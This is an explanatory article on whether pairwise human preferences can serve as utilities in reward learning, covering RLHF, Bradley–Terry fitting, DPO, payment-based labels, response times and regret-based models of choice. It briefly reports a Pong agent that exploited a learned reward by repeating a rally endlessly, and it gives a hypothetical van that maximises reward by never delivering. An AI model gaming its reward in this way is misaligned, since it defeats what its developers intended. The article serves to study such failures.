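# Whether Pairwise Human Preferences Can Stand In for Utilities in Reward Learning

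## How comparisons between two answers become a reward

Preference-based reward learning trains AI systems on people's judgements, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for doing well. A person sees two outputs, such as two chatbot answers to the same question, and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices, fit a function that gives every output a score, and train the system to produce outputs with high scores. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It tries something, gets a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever brought a higher number.

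Reward learning turns people's choices between two answers into numbers. These numbers can be read as estimates of utility, the economists' term for a number that expresses how much an outcome is worth to a person. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) states the usual assumption that every answer to every prompt has a fixed but unknown value to humans, and that comparisons are evidence about this value. A record that someone picked A over B doesn't include how much better A is, so any information about this in the reward has to come from assumptions about how people choose.

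### What annotators provide

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the system's behaviour and marked which they preferred. They could also mark a tie, and the researchers dropped any pair that a contractor could not compare. A neural network learned to predict these choices from a reward that it assigned to each moment of a clip. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy, meaning the behaviour of the system, to maximise the predicted reward. These processes ran at the same time, so new clips came from the current policy. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although the policy never had access to the true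 reward. About 900 comparisons, which took under an hour of human time, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Atari was harder, and with 5,500 comparisons the method matched or beat ordinary training on some games but fell short on others.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, set the pattern for chatbots. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers so that it responds to requests instead of continuing the text. Annotators (anyone, paid labeler or user, whose comparisons or ratings go into training) then compare several of its answers to the same prompt. The developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, usually a second language model that outputs a single score. Finally, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy.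 According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, latest version November 2026), InstructGPT used about 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and each ranking contains 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues report that, in their experience, people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, but they give no figures. Their experiment on comparisons and scores replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, so it didn't test human consistency. They fitted the reward network either to the program's comparisons or directly to its scores. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the scores were hard to fit. On Atari,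 where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither did consistently better. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still gives consistency as the reason for using comparisons.

One reason to collect comparisons instead of ratings is that one annotator's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3, yet both can agree that answer A is better than answer B. But a comparison doesn't record how much better A is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, lists this as the format's drawback, describing comparisons as simple but liable to hide intensity. As Lambert describes, Anthropic's early interface recorded intensity on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but the training then reduced each mark to a win or loss. Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2 by requiring a larger gap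 between the two answers' scores when the preference was stronger. It dropped this method for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual reward model rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the utilities of two options, the chance that a person chooses A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_A - u_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

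The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a large positive difference gives nearly 100%. The factor $\beta$ is the choice precision, which sets how sharply choices follow utility differences. When it is zero, people choose at random, and when it is high, they nearly always choose the better option. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

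Nobody observes $\beta$ separately. Developers therefore fit a single score $r$, which stands for $\beta$ times the utility, and take the chance of choosing A to be $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. For each comparison they compute a loss,

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big),$$

which is small when the chosen answer already scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. Then they adjust the reward model until the average loss is as low as they can get it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

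Suppose annotators choose answer A over answer B 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1. The logistic function gives those odds when A scores $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, above B. Minimising the loss leads to the same gap. The average loss per comparison is 0.69 when the scores are equal and falls to its minimum of 0.56 at a gap of 1.10. At a gap of 3, where the model predicts that A wins 95% of the time, the loss is 0.80 because the model is penalised heavily for the quarter of comparisons that B wins. If annotators also choose B over C 75% of the time, the gaps add up and A scores 2.20 above C. The model then predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1, even though nobody has compared A with C.

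That prediction can be wrong. If annotators chose A over C only 60% of the time, no three scores would reproduce all three win rates, and the fitted scores would only approximate them. Developers may never find out. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons cover only a sparse part of the possible answers. Annotators may compare a given pair once or not at all, so the reward model has to estimate the win rate from pairs that look similar.

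The fit determines only the gaps between scores. Scores of 2.20, 1.10 and 0 fit the example exactly as well as 102.20, 101.10 and 100. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that training aims for. So if an answer about cooking scores 5 and an answer about tax scores 3, the scores do not show that the first answer is worth more to anyone.

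The unit is also arbitrary, and this matters more. A fitted gap of 1.10 could be a utility gap of 1.10 with a precision of 1, 0.11 with a precision of 10, or 11 with a precision of 0.1. An annotator who hardly cares but reads closely can make the same choices as one who cares a great deal but skims. Utility is in effect measured in units of noise, so the measurement depends on what we assume about the noise. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs. On that assumption, the same 75% win rate implies a gap of 1.25 instead of 1.10. The logistic curve is also only one option, as Halpern and colleagues note, and other curves correspond to other kinds of noise. Under Bradley–Terry, a 99% win rate implies a gap 4.2 times as large as a 75% win rate does, while with normally distributed noise the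 figure is 3.4. A single win rate can't show which curve is right, but enough data on chains of answers like A, B and C could help to decide.

### What training then maximises

In the last stage the developers train the policy $\pi$ to earn a high expected reward without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

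Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes drift. (Papers often write $\beta$ for this weight, which is unrelated to choice precision.) The KL limit is there because the reward model is accurate only for answers that resemble the ones annotators judged. Christiano and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. In Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use the KL limit.

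The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by $\ln 3$, the trained policy favors the higher-reward answer by 3 to 1 at $\lambda = 1$ and by $3^{10}$ to 1, about 59,000 to 1, at $\lambda = 0.1$. The outcome therefore depends on the size of the reward gap as well as its sign, and an error that looks minor in the reward model can shift a lot of probability, as Halpern and colleagues warn.

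Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs this formula backwards. If the reward determines the best policy, then the policy also determines the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}.$$

The last term cancels in any comparison between two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore put the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO is simpler as a result, but it relies on the same assumptions about how people choose, and Lambert stresses that it still fits a reward, though an implicit one.

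By late 2026, comparisons are one of several ingredients of training. For tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, developers increasingly use the result of the check as the reward. Lambert describes preference training as the stage for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Language models also now do much of the judging that people used to do, and outsiders do not know how much each contributes in the latest systems. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, collects no new human labels. Its RLHF stage uses a reward model that others had already published, and reusing a reward model means adopting the assumptions behind it.

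Public leaderboards also use comparisons. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. Arena uses the votes to rank the models. Lambert reports in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that the company behind Arena reached revenue of about 100 million dollars a year in 2026, some eight months after it began selling such tests to businesses.

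### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Ordinal information only ranks options, for example A above B and B above C. Cardinal information also gives the relative sizes of the differences, for example that the difference between C and B is four times the difference between B and A. The zero and unit of a cardinal scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but changing them doesn't change the ratios between differences. Training a policy requires cardinal information because a policy is a set of probabilities. Whether it is better to always give answer B or to toss a coin between A and C depends on how close B is in value to each of them, which the ranking doesn't determine.

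In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a cardinal utility from choices between lotteries, meaning gambles with known odds. Their theorem sets four conditions. The person must be able to rank any two lotteries or be indifferent between them (completeness). If they prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C (transitivity) and find some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not reverse their order (independence). Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, and that function is unique apart from its zero and its unit.

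We can measure a person's utility for B by giving A the value 1 and C the value 0, then offering the person a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. We vary $p$ until the person is indifferent between the two. If that happens at $p = 0.8$, the utility of B is 0.8.

RLHF annotators see two finished answers and pick one, rather than facing a gamble of this kind. Somebody for whom B is worth 0.8 and somebody for whom it is worth 0.1 will both pick A over B and B over C. Choices between sure outcomes are ordinal, so even a person who satisfied all four conditions would not supply the data the theorem needs. Lambert, who treats the theorem as the theoretical justification for constructing a reward function at all, raises a separate and fair objection. Real preferences violate the theorem's conditions, since they drift and depend on how the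 options are presented.

Bradley–Terry estimates strength of preference from how often people choose differently when they face the same pair, instead of from the gambles they would accept. In the worked example, the two win rates of 75% put B halfway between A and C, so giving B every time earns the same expected reward as tossing a coin between A and C. Gambles might have put B at 0.8, in which case giving B every time is clearly better. The two methods agree only if the noise in people's choices tracks the utilities that their gambles would reveal. That may be roughly true for some kinds of choice, but the comparisons alone cannot confirm it.

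### What has to hold

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists assumptions that RLHF inherited from older fields, including that human preferences exist, that all of them can be quantified, and that a higher score means better behaviour. For pairwise comparisons, six more specific conditions must hold if the fitted reward is to track how much outputs are worth to people. Accuracy in predicting new choices does not test most of these conditions, because a reward model can predict choices very well even when the choices are a poor guide to that worth.

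1. The annotator has a stable preference. Faced with the same pair tomorrow, or with the two answers in the other order, the same person makes the same choice, apart from random slips.
2. The annotator sees what matters. The utilities in the formula belong to outcomes, while the annotator judges a text or a clip, often before it has had any consequences.
3. The annotator reports the preference honestly, and does not choose with an eye to steering the trained system.
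4. The annotator shows the strength of the preference through choice frequencies, so that larger differences in utility produce fewer errors. Suppose annotators pick the correctly spelled answer 99% of the time and the answer with the safer drug dose 75% of the time. The fitted gap for spelling is then about four times the gap for the dose.
5. One can pool the annotators. A single reward model treats disagreement as noise around a shared judgement. Where people really do want different things, an idealised Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda score, the share of comparisons an option wins against options drawn at random, which need not match the ranking by average utility.
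6. The annotator is better off for getting what they chose. Welfare, or how well a person's life goes, can come apart from what the person picks on a screen.

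## One user, two models that are better on different prompts

Suppose a developer must choose between two versions of a chatbot that differ on only three prompts. On a medical question, model A gives correct advice and model B makes a dangerous error. On the other two prompts, model B has better spelling and style. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) assigns 100 units of utility to correcting the medical error and 0.2 to each improvement in style, so model A is better by 99.6 units. But an annotator who compares the answers one prompt at a time prefers B's answer twice and A's once, so a method that counts wins picks B.

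Nobody disagrees with anybody in this example. There is a single set of preferences, the developer's, and the comparisons leave out how much each prompt matters. (Something similar goes missing when people with different amounts at stake disagree.)

A third model usually can't be trained to give the best answer to every prompt, with A's medical advice and B's prose, because the same network weights produce the answers to all prompts and the KL limit keeps the policy close to where it started. If it could, rankings would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these may have had bad labels, which a good model should fit worse, so 27% probably overstates the real conflicts between prompts. Still, training makes some answers worse while improving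 others, and win-or-lose labels contain no information about which prompts matter.

### The impossibility proof

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always find the developer's preferred model if its only data are choices between answers to the same prompt. They assume that the developer's preferences over whole models meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The value of a model is then a sum over prompts,

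$$U(\pi)=\sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the utility of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The zero for each prompt and the overall unit are still arbitrary, but we can't multiply $r$ by 500 on the style prompts alone. The relative size of the gaps on different prompts is part of the preference.

Suppose two models differ on one medical prompt and one style prompt, and one developer runs a health service while another runs a copy-editing service.

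| | Gap on the medical prompt (A's answer is better) | Gap on the style prompt (B's answer is better) | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health service | 100 | 0.2 | A |
| Copy-editing service | 0.2 | 100 | B |

Both developers agree that A gives the better medical answer and B writes the better prose, so their comparisons would be identical no matter how many they collected. A training method would therefore return the same model to both developers, and that model would be the wrong one for one of them.

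The proof is short and, for error-free choices, hard to dispute. But "always" is a demanding standard, since a method could fail in this case and still do well in nearly every case that comes up in practice. The theorem also doesn't show how bad a failure would be.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, work out the cost in the worst case. They treat a language model as a set of strategies learned in pretraining, plus a rule for deciding which strategy handles which query. There are far too many queries for the rule to get each one right. The annotator compares the strategies' answers on every query and never makes a mistake. The following numbers fit their simplest example, in which the model has to use one strategy for everything:

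| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Comparisons won, out of 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Strategy C has the highest total but isn't the best on any single query. RLHF ranks the strategies by comparisons won and picks A. Zhao and colleagues prove that this kind of loss isn't specific to RLHF. For any pretrained model with $m$ strategies and any method that learns only from comparisons, there are utilities for which the best reachable model is better than the trained one by a factor of order $\sqrt{m}$. This is also a worst case, and typical losses could be much smaller.

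They think careful reasoning is a real example of strategy C, because a model that double-checks and backtracks uses unnecessary words on easy questions but gets hard ones right that it would otherwise get wrong. To test this, they took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without, and had the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them in place of a human annotator. It chose the answer without backtracking for a large majority of the questions. This is weak evidence about human annotators, though it would be odd if they preferred the longer of two correct answers.

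### What a win rate measures

Defenders of the Bradley–Terry model reply to the impossibility proof that real choices are noisy, and that the noise carries information about strength of preference. If larger gaps in utility produce fewer mistakes, the health service's annotators will make fewer mistakes on the medical prompt than the copy-editing service's annotators, and the two datasets will no longer be identical. This reply is mathematically correct. If choices follow the logistic curve with the same precision on every prompt, and annotators judge each pair many times, the win rates determine all the gaps up to a common unit.

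The problem is the assumption about precision, because how often annotators make mistakes depends on how easy the difference is to see as well as on how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous health advice. Both corrections may win nearly 100% of the time, and Bradley–Terry would then assign them equal value.

Even when the assumption holds, large gaps are very hard to measure. The worse answer wins about once in 150 comparisons with a fitted gap of 5, and about once in 22,000 with a gap of 10. Telling these gaps apart would take several hundred judgements of the same pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove for linear reward functions that the estimation error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

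Real datasets have far fewer repeats. According to Whitfill and Slocum, they typically contain one comparison per pair of answers. MultiPref, a public dataset with unusually rich annotations, has four per pair, each from a different person. If we ignore ties, four choices allow only five win rates.

Repeating the same pair may not be necessary, however. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that a neural network gives similar scores to similar answers, so comparisons of similar pairs partly substitute for repeats. This smoothness also keeps the fitted gaps finite, since a pair with a single label would otherwise push its gap towards infinity. In their simulations, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to 50 comparisons produced gaps that correlated at about 0.5 with the true ones. It did equally well when the simulated annotators never made a mistake, so the information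 about strength must have come from how the items related to each other rather than from noise in the labels.

This helps less with chatbots, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, whereas the simulation allowed any item to be compared with any other. Kaufmann and colleagues accept that if a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, there is no basis for comparing utilities across the two. Likewise, a utility gap on a medical prompt and one on a style prompt end up on the same scale only because the model assumes equal precision for both.

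Zhao and colleagues add that this assumption is mostly impossible to verify and that developers would have to know the right noise curve in advance. They also show that some plausible curves don't help. Suppose people choose A with probability $u_A/(u_A+u_B)$. A win rate of 75% then means that A is worth three times as much as B, but the utilities could be 3 and 1 or 0.003 and 0.001. Win rates therefore can't distinguish a high-stakes query from a trivial one, and the worst-case loss is of order $m$.

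Some evidence suggests that weak preferences flip more often than strong ones, as Bradley–Terry requires. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices originally marked "slightly better" were less consistent, and the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" group. These results don't show that the same curve relates preference strength to flip rate for errors as different as a typo and a wrong drug dose.

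### Asking annotators what they would pay

A more direct approach is to ask people how strong their preferences are. Labels such as "slightly better" help a little, and *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan et al., 2025) shows how to train on labels of any granularity. But a developer who has to weigh gains on some prompts against losses on others needs to know how many slight improvements add up to a large one, which the labels don't specify.

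Whitfill and Slocum measure preferences in money, because five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar. They hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, to build a dataset called CardinalPrefs. Annotators stated the most they would be happy to spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one, a measure economists have long used and call willingness to pay. The dataset has over 25,000 judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Annotators reported that naming an amount made each item take about 6–10% longer.

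The amounts in the examples look sensible. One annotator put a value of 6.34 on replacing the answer "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error, with a proper explanation of data structures. The difference between two accurate explanations of "nuclear family" got a value of 0.13. The researchers divided each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation to put them on a common scale.

Training then needs only a small change. If $w$ is the amount for moving from answer $y$ to answer $y'$, the loss is

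$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2,$$

so the reward gap should equal the payment. With DPO's implicit reward in place of $r$, this gives a method called cardinal DPO (CDPO). Whitfill and Slocum prove that a reward fitted in this way always leads to the preferred model if the data cover every pair of answers and payments equal utility differences. The second condition is a big assumption, and they ran three experiments to see whether payments help in practice.

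The first experiment comes closest to the original problem. Annotators looked at two models that differed on three prompts. For each prompt they chose an answer and named a payment, then said which model they preferred overall. DPO used the choices to decide how to mix the two models, while CDPO used the payments. A method was counted as right if it gave more weight to a model that the annotator liked at least as much as the other. Over 401 cases, CDPO was right 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%.

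The two methods disagreed in only 48 of the 401 cases. In those 48, CDPO, which uses payments, was right 91.7% of the time, and DPO, which uses simple choices, was right 33.3% of the time. The figures add up to more than 100% because a tie between the models counts as a success for both methods. They imply 12 ties, 32 cases that only CDPO got right and 4 that only DPO got right, so payments did clearly better where the methods disagreed. In the other 353 cases, simple choices gave the same answer as payments. With three ordinary prompts, the model that wins more comparisons is usually the better one, and cases like the dangerous medical error are the exception.

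A reader might reasonably trust the direction of this result more than its size. The annotators who judged the models had just put a price on each difference, and adding up those prices is a natural way to reach an overall verdict. Whitfill and Slocum also report piloting several versions of the experiment and expanding the one that looked promising, which tends to inflate an effect.

The second experiment used a reward model's scores as the true rewards, in place of human judgments. CDPO received the exact difference between two answers' scores, while DPO received only which score was higher. When a 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on these labels, CDPO's average true reward was 50% higher than DPO's. CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000, and its advantage was greatest on pairs with large score differences. This shows how valuable perfect information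 about preference strength would be, but not that people can supply it. The comparison also put DPO at a disadvantage because the simulated choices contained no errors, and Bradley–Terry is supposed to recover preference strength from that noise.

The third experiment used the real payments to train the same kind of chatbot. The table gives the results in percent.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
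| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8 | 5.9 |

As the theory predicts, CDPO does better where more is at stake and somewhat worse on style. But both methods are close to chance in the first row, so neither model had learned the annotators' preferences well. The Arena-Hard result is 55% more wins, but from a very low base and without error bars. The results also depend on the strength of the KL limit. With a much looser limit, CDPO favoured the preferred answer 65.0% of the time and DPO 50.0%, while with a tighter one both fell to 34.0%. CDPO stayed ahead on the payment-weighted measure in all three settings.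 The two were nearly equal on tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU.

Whitfill and Slocum also offer two pieces of evidence that Bradley–Terry gets preference strength wrong, and neither is convincing. The first is that CDPO's squared error in predicting payments on held-out data was 56% lower than DPO's. A model trained on payments should predict them better, so this shows little more than that the payments contain a learnable signal. The second is that the payments don't follow a logistic distribution. Bradley–Terry only makes an assumption about the noise in choices between two given answers, so the gaps in strength between answers can have any distribution across a dataset.

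The payments also have weaknesses. They were hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which real and hypothetical payments were not very different, and if people exaggerate everything by the same factor, the ratios between payments stay the same. It would be worse if they exaggerated more for some kinds of answer, for example because they can look concerned about safety without paying anything. The annotators were also pricing answers to questions other people had asked, and it isn't obvious what correct advice about someone else's medication is worth to a healthy undergraduate. Only one person labelled each training item, and on a small shared set the annotators' agreement was only about 67%. Part of the data used a different scale, on which annotators valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement.

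### Inferring strength from response times

Payments require extra work from annotators, while labelling software can record how long each choice takes at no cost. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. If $d$ is the utility difference and $a$ the height of the threshold, the chance of choosing the better option and the average decision time are

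$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ad}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(ad)}{d}.$$

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that without the times this reduces to the logit model, which for two options is Bradley–Terry. With the times, large gaps become much easier to measure. The fitted gaps of 5 and 10 from before correspond to $d = 2.5$ and $d = 5$ when $a = 1$. Their win rates are 99.3% and 99.995%, but their average decision times, 0.39 and 0.20, differ by a factor of two. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that, under the same theory of decisions, choices alone are not always enough for a model to adapt to a new person from a few examples, but choices with response times are.

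Sawarni and colleagues developed a training loss that combines choices with response times and tested it on a large set of image comparisons. It estimated rewards considerably better than using choices alone. However, they generated both the choices and the response times from the drift-diffusion model, so their experiments show what is possible if people decide as the model describes.

For chatbot answers this is doubtful. Annotators have to read before they can decide, and some read faster than others. Kaufmann and colleagues designed their method, ResponseRank, to cope with such differences. It first groups comparisons that should be similar in other respects, for example those by the same annotator on texts of similar length. Within each group it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest, and it uses only this order. The reward model then has to produce gaps in the same order, all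 of them above zero. For three comparisons with gaps $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, fastest first, training maximises

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_3}}{e^{s_3}+1}.$$

The 1 in each denominator represents a gap of zero, which has to come last. A group with a single comparison has only one factor, of the same form as the last one above. That factor is the Bradley–Terry probability, so developers can include comparisons without response times. The method also works with any other signal of preference strength.

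In simulations, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry with 61–83% of the data. Its gaps correlated with the true ones at 0.56 to 0.68, compared with 0.50 to 0.53 for Bradley–Terry. The results on real annotations from MultiPref were less encouraging for response times. The researchers trained reward models with several signals and scored them on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models identify the better answer.

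| Signal of strength | RewardBench 2 score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |
| Annotator's own label, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |

Response times did no better than random numbers, and both were worse than using no signal. The times correlated at only −0.05 to −0.08 with agreement among annotators, but at +0.47 with text length. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref may be a poor test, because its annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences and justify their choices while being timed. A simpler task might give cleaner times, but a typo takes a second to spot and a wrong dose may take minutes to check, so ranking by response time could still easily put the spelling correction above the medical one.

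Agreement worked best, with a gain of 3.0 points, and matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But it needs four annotations for every pair, while the Bradley–Terry model it beat used one, so it doesn't save any annotation work. Agreement among annotators is also close to a win rate, so it can be high even when the difference matters little, as with an obvious spelling mistake. The benchmark tests only whether the reward model ranks answers correctly. It is unknown whether the gaps between its rewards match how much people care, because real datasets have no true utilities to check against.

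### Comparing differences across prompts

The impossibility proof covers data in which every comparison stays within one prompt. One way to avoid the result is to ask annotators about two prompts at once, such as whether the improvement in the medical answer is bigger than the improvement in the style answer. The health service and the copy-editing service would answer this differently. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, enough comparisons of differences determine a utility function up to its zero and unit, so annotators would never have to give a number.

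In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) built a version of DPO that uses answers to questions about which of two preferences is stronger. The method trains the model to give the stronger preference a larger reward gap. On a standard dataset, one variant identified the better answer about 8 percentage points more often than the nearest alternative, even though one of the alternatives had direct access to the numerical differences. But the labels came from scores that language models had assigned. When the researchers instead asked a language model the questions directly, the trained model wrote better answers but was no better at telling which of two answers was preferred. They did not test whether people can answer such questions consistently.

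Developers may need only a little of this information. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that a few cardinal judgements are enough to keep the worst-case loss below a fixed factor. The number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of $m$. They suggest that annotators could state the size of some preferences or flag especially bad answers. In the three-prompt example, one flag on model B's medical advice would reverse the decision, provided the annotator recognises the error.

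## Judging behaviour from clips and log files

Knowing how strongly someone prefers one option helps only if we also know what the preference is about. The Bradley–Terry formula uses a utility for each option, and for a clip of a moving robot it isn't obvious what that utility measures. The annotator may care about what happens in the clip or about what it is likely to lead to. The problem is worse with a log file, because the annotator has to guess what the agent did.

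### What people compare in a clip

Christiano and colleagues assumed that their contractors compared the total reward collected within each clip, and most later work does the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this total the partial return and doubt that people choose by it. If $\sum_A r$ is the reward collected during clip A, the partial-return model is

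$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum\nolimits_A r - \sum\nolimits_B r\Big).$$

Suppose a delivery van loses one point for every step it takes, and its destination is four steps away. In clip A, it drives three steps towards the destination and stops next to it. In clip B, it drives three steps the other way. The van loses three points in each clip, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose between them at random.

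Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret instead, meaning how far each clip falls short of the best available behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy would collect from situation $s$ onwards. If chance plays no part, then

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big(\sum r + V^*(\text{end})\Big), \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\text{regret}_B - \text{regret}_A).$$

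| | Clip A (towards the destination) | Clip B (away from it) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 |
| Best total from the start | −4 | −4 |
| Best total from the end | −1 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 6 |

With these numbers, the regret model predicts that people choose clip A 99.8% of the time. In other cases the two models predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car's clip has the higher partial return because only the second car has lost points so far.

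When outcomes depend on luck, regret measures the quality of the decision. It is the expected reward lost at each step by not taking the best action, summed over the clip. Buying a lottery ticket at poor odds therefore has positive regret even when the ticket wins.

This makes regret-based choices more informative about gambles. Suppose an agent can play safe and get 0, or gamble, with equal chances of winning $w$ or losing 10. Someone who compares partial returns without error will rank the winning clip first, the safe clip second and the losing clip last, whether $w$ is 9 or 11, so we can't learn from these choices whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who compares regret will prefer both gambling clips to the safe one if $w$ is 11, and the safe one to both if $w$ is 9. As Knox and colleagues point out, such choices are in effect choices between lotteries, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's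 theorem needs. But comparing regret is demanding for annotators, who would have to prefer a clip in which the agent loses 10 points to one in which it loses nothing.

Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices based on regret always determines which policies are best, but that choices based on partial return sometimes don't. Partial return can fail in this way even when the choices are noisy. If we add 2 points to every step in the van example, both three-step clips gain 6 points, and every comparison between clips of equal length stays the same. But the van now earns a point per step instead of losing one, so the best policy is to drive around forever without delivering anything.

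### The delivery experiment

To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a van game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the score by a point or two per step. Each participant drove the van before judging 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing people who had misunderstood the task or were too inattentive left 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

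The regret model predicted people's choices better than the partial-return model did, but neither predicted them very well. On choices held out from fitting, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57 and the partial-return model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%. This means the regret model typically gave the option that people chose a probability of about 57%, and the partial-return model about 54%.

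A second, more direct test compared pairs with the same difference in partial return. Among these, participants tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. So they were considering something that partial return leaves out.

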